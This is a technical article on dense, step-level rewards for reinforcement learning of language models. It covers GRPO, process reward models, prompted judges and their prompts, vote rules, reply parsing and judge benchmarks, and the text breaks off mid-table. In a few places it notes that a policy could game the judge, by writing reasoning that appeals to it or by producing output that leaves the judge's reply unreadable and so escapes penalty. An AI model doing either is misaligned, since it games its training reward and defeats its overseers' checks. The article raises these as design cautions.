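# Sentence- and step-level rewards from prompted language models

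## What a dense reward is and where it can come from

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes an answer, a checker or another model scores it, and training then makes the tokens (word fragments) of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. In most setups, the whole answer gets a single score, such as 1 if the final result of a mathematics problem is right and 0 if it is wrong. Step-level rewards instead score parts of an attempt, such as a sentence, a paragraph of reasoning, or one click by an agent in a web shop. Getting these scores used to require people to label steps by hand, or a model trained for the purpose. Since 2024, several research groups have obtained them by prompting a general-purpose language model.

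The *policy* is the language model being trained. The *judge* is an external model that scores parts of the policy's output and is not itself trained during the run. It is also called a critic, a verifier or a generative process reward model. A *rollout* is one complete answer or episode that the policy produces during training, and a *step* is any part of a rollout that gets its own score. For an agent, a step is one action together with the reply it receives. An *outcome reward* applies to the whole rollout, and a *step reward* applies to one step. Rewards are *sparse* when the policy receives one only at the end of a rollout and *dense* when it receives them for many steps. *Credit assignment* means working out which parts of a rollout helped or hurt its outcome.

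### How a reward changes the model

Nearly all of this work uses policy-gradient methods, whose core Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes in one line:

change in parameters ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(token | text so far)

π is the probability that the policy gives to a token at a certain position. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that token more likely there, and Ψ is a score for how good the token was. A positive Ψ moves the parameters in that direction, a negative Ψ moves them the opposite way, and a Ψ of zero leaves them unchanged. Software computes the gradient from the model itself, so everything the model can learn about good and bad output has to come from Ψ.

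The simplest choice for Ψ is the total reward of the rollout, but this is noisy because the same policy can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward they would have expected anyway. The difference is called the *advantage*. Lambert notes that a baseline that does not depend on the chosen action reduces the noise without changing the gradient on average.

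Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in the early years of training on human feedback, gets its baseline from a *value model*, a second network that is trained to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. The value model is usually another copy of the language model. In the simplest form, a token's advantage is the reward that followed it minus that prediction. PPO also limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the policy. Once a token's probability has moved in the wanted direction by more than a set fraction, often 20%, PPO stops pushing it further.

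Because the value model's predictions change along the answer, PPO gives different tokens different advantages even when the only reward comes at the end. Suppose the value model predicts 0.9 before a sentence and 0.2 after it. A version of PPO that compares successive predictions will then assign most of the penalty to that sentence. PPO therefore already does a kind of credit assignment, but it is only about as good as the value model's predictions, and their quality is doubtful. Lambert writes that research has not settled on good practice for learning a value function from a language model. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a prompted judge instead, calls the resulting signals inaccurate because they rest on too few samples. The value model also takes up memory, alongside the policy, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting policy.

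Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, drops the value model. The policy writes a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and each rollout's reward R becomes an advantage by comparison with its neighbours:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token of the rollout then receives the same A. The method is simple and takes little compute, but it loses the token-by-token differences that PPO had.

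### Why one reward per rollout is a weak signal

The policy writes four rollouts for this problem: if three pens cost €2, how much do twelve pens cost after a 10% discount? The answer is €7.20.

| Rollout | Steps | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 lots; 4 × 2 = 8; 10% of 8 is 0.80, which leaves 7.20 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 lots; 4 × 2 = 8; 10% of 8 is 0.08; 8 − 0.80 = 7.20 | 1 | +1 |
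| 3 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 lots; 4 × 2 = 8; 8 − 0.10 = 7.90 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 12 × 2 = 24; 24 less 10% is 21.60 | 0 | −1 |

The group mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Rollout 2 contains a false statement (10% of 8 is not 0.08), and training makes that statement more likely along with the rest of the rollout. Only the last step of Rollout 3 is wrong, but its two correct steps receive the same −1.

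With enough rollouts, a sparse reward can still separate good steps from bad ones, because good steps turn up more often in answers that succeed. Across the group, the good opening "12 ÷ 3 = 4" collects +1, +1 and −1, while the bad opening "12 × 2 = 24" collects only −1. But longer rollouts need more samples. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter rollouts. According to the survey, a solution to an easy mathematics problem takes around 500 tokens, and one to a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to more than 30,000. Agent episodes can be longer still, averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one software-engineering setup. If such an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and the episode fails, dozens of sensible later actions get the same penalty.

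More samples will not help with a group in which every rollout fails. All four rewards and their mean are then 0, so every numerator in the formula is 0, and so is every advantage. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the advantages are also 0 when every rollout succeeds, and that the only gradient left comes from the KL term, which penalizes drift from the frozen starting model and carries no information about the task.

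Such groups are common early in training. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as an agent, with eight rollouts for each task. In the first iteration, all eight failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and in 14 of 16 groups on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The policy's success rate p roughly predicts these counts, since eight independent rollouts all fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. The untrained model solved 7.6% of ALFWorld episodes in familiar rooms, so all eight should fail 53% of the time, or in eight to nine groups of 16. It solved 4.4% on WebShop, which predicts about 11 groups of 16. The actual number is probably higher because some tasks are much harder than others, and rollouts of a hard task tend to fail together. The agent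 could still learn the format of a command from these groups, because the training software subtracted 0.1 for an output that was not a valid action, but it could not learn how to do the task, such as where to look for a cup.

A partial remedy is to skip the empty groups. *Rewarding the Unlikely* describes a buffer that collects only samples with a nonzero advantage and triggers an update once it is full. This gives each update a full batch of useful samples, but the problems that the policy always fails, which it most needs to learn, still contribute nothing. A step reward can rank the steps within a failed rollout if there is a way to tell which steps were good.

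### Labels from people

The most direct source of a dense reward is a person who reads the solution and marks each step. The best-known dataset of such marks is PRM800K, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues (2023). According to *ScalePRM* (2025), it used 800,000 human step labels to cover only 12,000 mathematics problems.

Nobody can keep annotators on hand to mark every rollout of a training run, so the labels serve to train a model that imitates them. This is a *trained step reward model*, usually called a process reward model or PRM. The developers take a language model, add a small output layer and let it read a solution up to the end of a step, which often means up to a blank line. The output is a probability p that the step is correct. If y is the human label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), each step adds this to the training loss:

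−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the model gives a step a probability of p = 0.9 of being correct, the loss is about 0.1 when the annotator marked the step correct and about 2.3 when they marked it wrong. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the labels. Lambert also describes a common version with three classes, −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and +1 for a correct one.

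It can be unclear whether a step should count as correct. In rollout 4 above, the first step is wrong, but "24 less 10% is 21.60" is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows the usual practice of labeling only the position of the first wrong step, because correctness may become ambiguous after it. Anyone who writes instructions for a prompted judge faces the same problem.

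Wu and colleagues applied human labels to ordinary prose in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). They asked people which sentence of an answer was false or which part of a sentence was irrelevant, then used this feedback to train separate reward models for factual errors, irrelevance and missing information. With a reward after every segment, they reported better results on long-form question answering and on making text less toxic.

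### Labels from finished answers

Math-Shepherd popularized a cheaper method that doesn't need an annotator. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes it as cutting a solution off after a given step, having a model finish it, and using the accuracy of the resulting answers as a proxy for the correctness of the step. If seven of eight continuations from the second step of rollout 3 reach €7.20 and none from the third step do, the labels are 7/8 and 0, which points to an error in the third step.

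The method needs a reference answer for every problem. It also uses a lot of computation, because a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes eighty extra generations. OmegaPRM, for example, reduces the number of generations by using binary search to find the first error, testing the middle of the solution and then the middle of whichever half contains the error.

A more serious problem is that the label measures how often a model reaches the right answer after a step, not whether the step is correct. After the false statement in rollout 2, a capable model might notice the error and still finish correctly six times out of eight, which would give a false step a label of 0.75. A weaker model might never recover. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for a step's *value*, its expected contribution to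 the final answer, from labels for its local *correctness*. Value labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. Human labels cost more, but *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* observes that they do not tie the reward model to one policy.

*ScalePRM* uses neither annotators nor reference answers. It has a model verify each step many times independently, combines the verdicts into a label for that step, and trains a step reward model on the labels.

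Trained step reward models do not always improve reinforcement learning, wherever their labels come from. Liu and colleagues find that these models often beat whole-answer reward models at picking the best of several finished solutions to a multi-step problem. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where plain outcome rewards sometimes do better.

### Spreading or comparing outcomes

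Two further approaches produce step-level signals without judging the steps themselves. The first starts from a reward model that scores whole answers. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides this score among the answer's tokens using the attention weights the model already computes when scoring, which indicate how strongly each token contributed to the score. If the score is 0.6 and three parts of the answer have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, they receive rewards of 0.12, 0.30 and 0.18. This requires no extra model and almost no extra computation.

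The method is also equivalent to potential-based shaping, in which the extra reward for each move equals the change it makes to a fixed score of the situation. Over a rollout, all the scores cancel except the first and last, so the policy cannot collect extra reward by taking detours, and the best policy stays the same. Few other dense rewards have this guarantee. But attention weights are never negative, so a sound sentence in a badly scored answer is still penalized. The method also cannot be used when the reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with a reference, because such a program has no attention weights.

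The second approach suits agents, whose rollouts often pass through the same situation, such as the same page of an online shop. GiGPO and GraphGPO compare the outcomes of rollouts that share a state and credit the actions accordingly. Fan and colleagues note two limits. These methods have nothing to compare where no state recurs, and their information still comes from outcomes, so a task on which every rollout fails gives no signal.

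### Asking a language model

The remaining option is to put the question to a model that can already answer it. This practice came from evaluation, where researchers compared chatbots by giving a strong language model a question, two answers and some instructions, and asking which answer was better. Lambert recounts that many then began to use these judgments as training data too.

*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) sketches the early history of using language models to provide rewards. Kwon and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 as the reward function in reinforcement learning, which worked better than a reward model trained on labelled examples, though not as well as the true reward. Another group had GPT-4 write the code for a reward function. Also in 2023, Lee and colleagues had an off-the-shelf language model compare pairs of responses, and used its preferences to train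 a reward model that scored whole responses. This saved the cost of human annotators, but the reward was as sparse as before.

Cao and colleagues wanted feedback on individual passages, but objected that human feedback was expensive and that a reward model trained on it was of little use outside its own task. A prompted judge avoids both problems because it needs no labels or training, and changing the task only requires rewriting the prompt. But since the judge hasn't been trained for the task, its scores are only as good as its general ability to spot a bad step. Zhang has a more basic reservation about both prompted judges and trained step reward models. Their scores are a proxy for credit until someone has checked them against what happens when the policy continues from that point or takes a different action there.

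Three systems show how the idea has developed. RELC (Cao et al., 2024, from McGill University, Google and other institutions) used GPT-3.5 to mark spans in the output of the much smaller GPT-2 Large on sentiment control, detoxification and summarization, and also tried using Llama 2 7B to judge its own output. CAPO (Xie et al., 2025, from Renmin University of China and Tencent) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to identify the wrong steps in mathematical solutions by models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. DM-PRM (Fan et al., December 2026, from the University of Illinois, New York University and Yale) scores the actions of household and shopping agents with Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" that answers yes/no questions with probabilities instead of text.

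## Writing the request to the judge

A prompted judge has not been trained for the job, so the request has to include the task, the policy's attempt cut into steps, a question about those steps and a format for the answer. Here is a request for the pens problem, with a new four-step attempt.

```
Problem: Three pens cost €2. How much do twelve pens cost after a 10% discount?
Correct final answer: €7.20

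Attempt:
[1] Twelve pens are 12 ÷ 3 = 4 lots of three.
[2] Four lots cost 4 × 2 = 8 euros.
[3] 10% of 8 is 0.08.
[4] 8 − 0.08 = 7.92, so the pens cost €7.92.

Check every step, even if the final answer is correct. A step is wrong if it misreads the problem, calculates wrongly or draws a conclusion that does not follow. Do not mark a step as wrong only because it uses a wrong result from an earlier step, or because you would have used another method. If you are unsure, treat the step as correct.

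Write one short line of checking per step. Then finish with the word WRONG, a
colon and the numbers of the wrong steps, separated by commas, or "none".
```

A good reply would be:

```
[1] 12 ÷ 3 = 4, correct.
[2] 4 × 2 = 8, correct.
[3] 10% of 8 is 0.80, not 0.08.
[4] 8 − 0.08 = 7.92, correct for the number it starts from.
WRONG: 3
```

The training software reads only the last line and penalizes the tokens of step 3. RELC, CAPO and DM-PRM each settle these points differently.

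### Where one step ends

A step should be small enough that one verdict applies to all of it. The software also has to be able to locate the step in the policy's output, because it assigns the reward to the step's tokens.

In RELC, Cao and colleagues let the judge choose the units it evaluates. In their sentiment task, the policy continues a film review by only 15 to 20 tokens, so judging each sentence would be little better than judging the whole output. The judge quotes the shortest phrases that express the sentiment. One example in the prompt is "I didn't enjoy the book because the story was quite boring", for which the right answer is "didn't enjoy" and "quite boring".

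In mathematics, a mistake usually takes up a whole line of reasoning. Splitting at full stops is unreliable there because a simple rule also cuts "7.20" in half. Xie and colleagues instead split at blank lines, which the Qwen models naturally put between steps, and wrap each piece in a numbered tag, counting from 0. This method is easy to reproduce, but some pieces have no content. One solution they print is split into 13 pieces, and several are lead-ins such as "Simplifying the equation, we get:", with the equation itself in the next piece. The judge marked one lead-in, "Solving for v, we find:", as an incorrect step, although it makes no claim that could be wrong. Joining each lead-in to the equation after it would prevent this.

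The natural unit for an agent is the turn, as in DM-PRM. *TRACE* (2026) likewise cuts a search agent's rollouts at its tool calls. The environment's reply belongs in the step because an action is hard to judge without it. For example, "open fridge 1" may open the fridge or do nothing. *Cliff* (2026) numbers the lines of computer programs.

These rules ignore meaning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two alternatives. One uses the policy's confidence in its own next token to decide where a step begins. The other, StepWiser, prompts a language model to divide the reasoning into coherent chunks that each serve a single purpose. Xie and colleagues suggest that the judge could divide and assess a solution in the same call, though they did not try this in their experiments. But if two replies divide the same solution in different places,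 the software cannot compare them by step number.

Better step boundaries may not be enough to make step rewards useful. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried sentence ends, line breaks and explicit step tags as boundaries, and took step rewards from language-model judges, rules and entropy heuristics. None of these gave a useful learning signal on any of three model sizes or either of two datasets. The paper also found that a plausible reward for linear algebra looked quite different from one for logical inference, which suggests that the question to the judge has to fit the task.

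### What to ask about a step

The judge can be asked four different questions about a step, and their answers can differ. The table applies them to step 4 of the attempt above, which is a correct deduction from an earlier mistake, and to the false statement in rollout 2 of the previous section, which did no harm.

| Question | "8 − 0.08 = 7.92", after the mistake in step 3 | "10% of 8 is 0.08", in a rollout that still reached €7.20 |
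|---|---|---|
| Is the step correct in itself? | Yes | No |
| Did it make progress? | Unclear: the right operation on a wrong number | No |
| Did it cause the outcome? | No, step 3 did | No, the next step ignored it |
| Is it the first wrong step? | No, step 3 is | Yes |

CAPO asks the judge whether each step is **correct in itself**. Xie and colleagues instruct the judge to verify each step independently, and add that a step is not incorrect merely because it uses an earlier wrong conclusion. They report that preliminary experiments favoured this wording. The judge does not always follow the instruction. In the 13-piece solution, it listed pieces 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11 as incorrect and explained that the error "propagates through the subsequent steps". But pieces 6, 7 and 9 only simplify earlier results, and do so correctly. The judge also left out piece 8, which makes a new mistake by adding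 a fraction over 10 to a fraction over 100 without converting it.

**First wrong step.** As with human labels, the request can cover only the earliest error, so that the judge need not rule on inherited mistakes. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, the judge gives the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. The prompt in *GenPRM* (2025) has the judge stop its analysis at the first error. With either request, a second, unrelated mistake, like the one in piece 8, goes unmarked.

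**Progress.** An agent's action can be valid and still useless, such as looking around a room for the fifth time. Fan and colleagues therefore ask the judge whether the step made progress toward completing the task, and they define progress. For household tasks, the judge should answer true if the agent goes to an unsearched place that could hold a needed object, picks up such an object, brings it where it belongs or uses the right appliance on it. The judge should answer false if nothing happens, or if the agent repeats a step, returns to a searched place without a reason or handles an object the task does not need. Without the clause about unsearched places, a judge could count every search of an empty cupboard as a failure and discourage the agent from searching.

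They also tried a new wording that asks the judge whether the step helped and tells it to credit a return to a known place if the agent then used something there. After 60 training iterations, the agent solved 72.9% of episodes in familiar rooms with the new wording and 72.1% with the old one. In unfamiliar rooms, it solved 77.1% with the new wording and 82.9% with the old one. They trained one agent per wording, so the six-point gap in unfamiliar rooms could partly be chance.

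*TRACE* gives a frozen model the rollout up to each tool call and measures progress by how predictable the correct answer has become, without asking the model a question. A call gains credit if its result makes the answer more predictable and loses credit if it makes the answer less predictable. This works only where a reference answer exists.

**Cause.** *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) asks, "Given this successful outcome, how necessary was each action?" *StraTA* (2026) uses a related test, with the policy as its own judge. After the episode, the policy lists the steps that neither contributed to success nor followed its strategy.

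The causal question is the hardest of the four because the judge has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Hindsight can also lead the judge to mark a sensible action as wrong because it turned out badly. The judge prompt for software-repair agents in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) addresses this by counting a thought or action as an error only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point and contributed to the failure. Opening the most likely file and finding no bug there is therefore not an error, and neither is a harmless mistake.

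*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the question more concrete by having the judge compare rollouts. The judge receives one successful rollout and an index of the failed ones for the same task. It identifies a recurring failure and returns the shortest stretch of the successful rollout that solves or avoids it, and the policy gets extra credit for that stretch. This gives the judge actual alternatives to compare, but the method cannot help with groups in which every rollout fails.

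It helps to tell the judge what is not an error, whatever question it is asked. The prompt in *Cliff* lists things never to flag, including a valid algorithm that differs from the reference, a line that is merely verbose, and a failed attempt that the writer later corrects. It also tells the judge to give the benefit of the doubt. The line about corrections matters for models that reason at length, because they often try something, notice that it fails and go back. If the judge marked every abandoned attempt as an error, the policy would learn to stop checking its work.

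### What the judge sees

*Examples.* Cao and colleagues build the RELC prompt from a definition of the task, three worked examples, and the output to be judged. They chose examples that cover both good outputs and the policy's typical errors, and the toxicity prompt includes a harmless sentence with the answer "None identified". Judges tend to copy the format of the examples, including any faults. In the toxicity prompt, one example labels its findings "[Toxic Span 1]" and another "[Span 1]", so the software has to accept both. The prompts for CAPO and DM-PRM contain no examples.

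*The reference answer.* Xie and colleagues give the judge a full reference solution. They argue that this makes judging easier, because the judge only has to find where the policy's reasoning stopped leading to a known answer. But their comparison shows almost no benefit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with and without the reference in the judge's prompt, and its average score over all benchmarks was 38.0 with it and 37.9 without. With the reference, the mathematics score was 0.7 points higher and the general reasoning score was 0.6 points lower. They suspect that a reference solution can confuse the judge when it takes a different route from the policy's.

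A reference can also lead the judge to check only the final answer. In the CAPO prompt, the judge first decides whether the solution is correct, and reviews the steps only if it is not. A judge that takes "correct" to mean a matching final answer would pass rollout 2 without finding its false statement. Yet CAPO's reward scheme has a separate level for correct answers with a flawed process, so it depends on the judge catching such cases. The sample request avoids this problem by having the judge check every step, whether or not the final answer matches.

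*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tests how the reference answer affects a judge. Some of its prompts differ only in whether they include the answer. In another version, the judge assesses the solution without the answer, then sees the answer and may revise its assessment. That prompt includes a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer despite an earlier false step. In a control version, the judge takes a second look without being shown anything new, which separates the effect of the answer from the effect of looking twice.

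Cao and colleagues make the outcome reward an optional part of the request, to keep the judge's feedback in line with the reward they ultimately want to raise. Of the three judge prompts they print, only the one for summaries includes it. There it appears as a score out of 10, with an instruction to mark fewer segments the higher the score is. The number of marked segments then depends partly on the outcome reward, so the step rewards repeat some of what the policy already receives. The request should also describe the score accurately. The printed prompt describes it as the overlap with a hidden human-written summary, while the caption describes it as a rescaled preference score.

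In DM-PRM, the last line of the log gives the episode's result, so Fan and colleagues checked whether the judge simply scored every step of a successful episode highly. Over the first 25 iterations of a household run, the kind of action explained 39% of the variance in the scores and the outcome explained 7%, so the scores depended more on the steps than on the outcome.

A judge that sees the whole rollout, including later steps, can tell whether a search led anywhere, but it can also blame the agent for things that nobody could have known at the time. In DM-PRM, the household question asks the judge to consider everything earlier in the log, while the shopping question refers to the whole log and counts a search only if the agent then opened a product from the page it led to. *CriticSearch* (2025) goes furthest in using hindsight, giving a frozen judge the complete search episode and the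 correct answer before it labels every turn as good or bad.

*Facts that software can establish.* When an agent clicks on something that isn't there, the simulated shop returns the same page with no message. A judge would have to compare two long pages to notice. Fan and colleagues have their software detect such clicks and note in the log that nothing happened. Their general limit of 400 characters per observation would have left only one or two of the ten products on a results page visible, so for the shop they cut each field to 90 characters and the page to 1,300.

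*The policy's reasoning.* The DM-PRM log includes the actions the environment executed but not the reasoning the policy wrote before them. The coding prompt in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* includes that reasoning, so the judge can distinguish a considered action from a lucky one. But the policy can then raise its score by writing reasoning that appeals to the judge.

### The form of the reply

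RELC's judge quotes the faulty words. Quotation suits prose, where a fault may be two words long, but the software then has to find those words in the output. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark on errors in scientific papers, makes this easier by requiring excerpts without quotation marks around them and separate excerpts for passages that are not adjacent. RELC's summary prompt also asks for a short label, such as "Irrelevant", after each quotation, which helps people who read the replies later.

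CAPO's judge returns a list of step numbers, which is shorter and requires no text matching. The format needs a fixed way to report that nothing is wrong, because otherwise a judge may report a nonexistent error just to give an answer. CAPO uses an empty list, *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) uses −1, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* pairs a null step number with a separate yes/no flag for errors.

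A judge can also score each step, say from 1 to 10. This distinguishes minor errors from serious ones, but the request has to define what each score means, and the judge may still apply the scale differently from one call to the next.

DM-PRM gets a finer scale from yes/no questions. Its judge is a general-purpose decision model rather than a chat model, and returns only a probability of "yes" for each question. For the four steps above it might return 0.96, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.30. The software doesn't have to interpret any text, but the user has no explanation to read when a number looks strange. An ordinary language model can provide something similar if its interface reveals token probabilities. The software asks a yes/no question and computes P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) from the first token of the answer.

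When the judge replies in text, its reasoning can influence the verdict only if it comes first, because a language model writes from left to right. Xie and colleagues ask for the answer directly, and in the printed case with the 13 pieces the explanation comes after the list. The judge in *CriticSearch* reasons before labeling, and the prompt in *GenPRM* requires a written analysis of each paragraph before the conclusion. Reasoning first makes replies longer, so the request needs a token limit that leaves room for the verdict.

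### One call for all steps or one call per step

CAPO's judge assesses all the steps of a solution in a single reply. DM-PRM asks a separate question about each step but puts up to 24 questions in one request, so a fifty-step episode takes three requests. Each request includes the task, the first observation and the log.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* includes a prompt for judging one step at a time. The judge is told that the earlier steps have already passed a check, and it decides only whether the first genuine error is in the current step. This avoids confusion over numbering, and the software can hide later steps from the judge and stop at the first yes. When the judge covers all the steps in a single reply, it can see its verdict on step 3 when it judges step 4. That can keep the verdicts consistent, but it can also spread a mistake, as may have happened with the inherited errors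 in the CAPO case. The disadvantage of separate calls is that they take more compute, because the judge rereads the problem and the earlier steps each time.

### Several replies and a vote

A judge that samples its replies with some randomness will not always flag the same steps. Xie and colleagues use this variation by requesting four replies per solution at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls the randomness) and combining them. Suppose four replies to the sample request end with "3", "3, 4", "3, 4" and "2, 3". Step 2 then has one vote, step 3 has four and step 4 has two.

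| Rule | A step counts as wrong if | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | every reply flags it | 3 |
| Majority | at least half of the replies flag it | 3, 4 |
| Union | any reply flags it | 2, 3, 4 |
| Average | no yes/no decision; the penalty is the share of replies that flag it | 0.25 for step 2, 1 for step 3, 0.5 for step 4 |

Intersection protects correct steps from a single bad reply but misses errors that only some replies catch. Union catches those errors but lets a single bad reply mark a correct step as wrong. With an even number of replies, "at least half" counts a tie against the step, which is why the correct step 4 is on the majority list. An odd number of replies avoids ties. Xie and colleagues also tested using a single reply in which the judge always picks its most likely next token, which they call the greedy option.

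The best rule differed between the two policies. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, intersection gave an average benchmark score of 18.8, against 16.4 to 17.0 for the other rules and 15.9 for plain GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, majority was the best rule at 37.0 and intersection the worst at 36.3, while plain GRPO scored 34.5. The choice of rule therefore mattered less for the larger policy than using step penalties at all.

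Xie and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that small models benefit from a strict rule and larger ones need more freedom to explore. They seem to have the rules backwards. They describe intersection as requiring all replies to agree before a step earns a positive reward, but by their own definition all replies must agree before it receives a penalty. That makes intersection the most lenient rule for the policy and union the harshest. A simpler explanation is that the small policy did better when the judge penalized only the clearest errors, but with so few policies, both explanations are guesses.

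### Replies that the software cannot use

When a run produces thousands of text replies, their faults are easy to overlook. Several of the faults below appear in the two complete replies that Xie and colleagues print.

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong notation | The CAPO judge lists whole step tags where the prompt asks for bare numbers | Extract the digits from inside the answer block only |
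| Shifted numbering | The policy's own heading "Step 1" stands inside the piece tagged 0 | Remove the policy's headings, or number from 1 to match them |
| Impossible number | The judge flags step 6 of a four-step solution | Reject the reply and ask again |
| Contradiction | The verdict is "incorrect" but the list is empty | Ask again |
| Extra text | The CAPO judge comments on the format before giving an empty list | Read only the marked block or the last line |
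| Missing verdict | The reply reaches the token limit before the list | Ask again with a higher limit or shorter reasoning |
| Quotation not found | The judge corrects a typing error while quoting | Ignore differences in spacing and punctuation, then ask again |
| Quotation found twice | "the worst" occurs in two sentences | Ask for a longer quotation or a sentence number |
| Wrong number of labels | Nine labels for ten turns | Reject the whole reply, since any label may be out of place |

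Shifted numbering is the most dangerous of these because the reply looks valid but the penalty falls on a correct sentence or step next to the faulty one. It is easy to fix once noticed. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the judge counts from 0 and the analysis counts from 1, so the software adds 1 to every answer except −1, which means "no mistake".

Asking the judge again works better if the new request includes what was wrong with its reply. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* checks the reply's format and whether the turn numbers in it exist, then gives the judge up to three more turns to correct any errors.

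If the retries fail too, the software should not record the solution as free of errors. In a scheme that only gives penalties, every solution with an unreadable reply would then escape penalty, and the policy would benefit from any output that causes such replies. With several replies per solution, the software can drop the unreadable one and count votes among the rest. Fan and colleagues have no text to parse, but requests to their judge can still fail. Their software retries, and if it still cannot score a batch, it stops the run. They point out that continuing without the scores would amount to running the underlying method under another name.

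## Testing the judge on labelled steps before training

A reply that the software can read may still be wrong. To find out how often, developers run the judge on steps that people have already marked as correct or wrong, and count its mistakes. Finding a weak judge this way wastes much less time and compute than finding it halfway through a training run.

### Counting mistakes

A *false alarm* is a correct step that the judge flags as wrong, and a *miss* is a wrong step that it marks as correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that the judge flags. *Recall* is the share of wrong steps that it flags, so a judge with 90% recall misses 10% of them. *Precision* is the share of flagged steps that are wrong.

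The outcome reward is a baseline for these numbers, because penalizing a whole failed rollout is equivalent to flagging every step in it. In the four pens rollouts from the first section, this flags all five steps of rollouts 3 and 4, only two of which are wrong, and misses the false statement in rollout 2. Its precision is therefore 40% and its recall is two thirds. A judge that does no better on real rollouts adds little, except in groups where every rollout fails.

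If a judge returns probabilities, developers have to choose a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. The *AUC* (area under the curve) avoids that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The four steps in the previous section had scores of 0.96, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.30. Only step 3 is wrong, and it has the lowest score, so the AUC is 1. But a threshold of 0.5 would also flag step 4, which is correct. Developers who use a threshold therefore also need the false-alarm rate and recall at that threshold.

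Many benchmarks only ask for the first wrong step. An answer counts as right if it names exactly that step, or says "none" for a flawless solution. *ProcessBench* combines two accuracies into one score, where a is the accuracy on solutions with an error and b the accuracy on solutions without one:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

F1 usually combines precision and recall, but here it combines the two accuracies, a and b, and stays close to the lower one. A judge that never finds an error has a = 0 and b = 100%, so its F1 is 0, whereas a plain average would be 50%. A judge gets the same score whether it is off by one step or by six.

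### What the benchmarks contain

*ProcessBench* has 3,400 solutions written by twelve open Qwen and Llama models. 400 answer grade-school problems from GSM8K, and the other 3,000 answer competition and Olympiad problems, 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Some models put a blank line after every formula and others rarely use blank lines, so *ProcessBench* used a language model to divide all the solutions again into complete steps. A judge may do worse on the fragments and lead-ins that result from splitting only at blank lines.

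The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed a qualifying exam. They counted a step as wrong if it miscalculated, drew an invalid conclusion, misapplied a concept or left out a necessary condition or justification. Three people marked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The makers discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed, about 30% of the total. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%. A policy will also produce debatable steps like those this filter removes, so a judge's benchmark score may overstate its accuracy in training.

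The labels also show that 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer contain a wrong step, rising to 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. An outcome reward therefore regularly reinforces mistakes on hard problems.

Other benchmarks cover different errors and subjects. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, PRMBench labels every step with specific types of error, grouped under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. A language model planted the errors in the solutions, and people checked the results. This makes labels cheaper, but planted errors may not resemble the ones a policy makes on its own. BIG-Bench Mistake marks the first logical error in a chain of reasoning. MR-Ben covers errors in mathematics, logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code.

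Who&When (2025) tests judges on records of tasks that teams of language-model agents failed. The judge has to name the agent responsible and the step at which it caused the failure. This is the causal question from the previous section, so a good score on mathematical errors is weak evidence that a judge will do well here.

### Prompted and trained models on the same solutions

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest comparison, with *ProcessBench* scores for prompted judges and trained step reward models. The table shows a selection, with the two accuracies for Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the benchmark. All numbers are percentages.

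| Model | First error found (Omni-MATH) | Flawless solutions passed (Omni-MATH) | F1 (Omni-MATH) | F1 (average of all four parts) |
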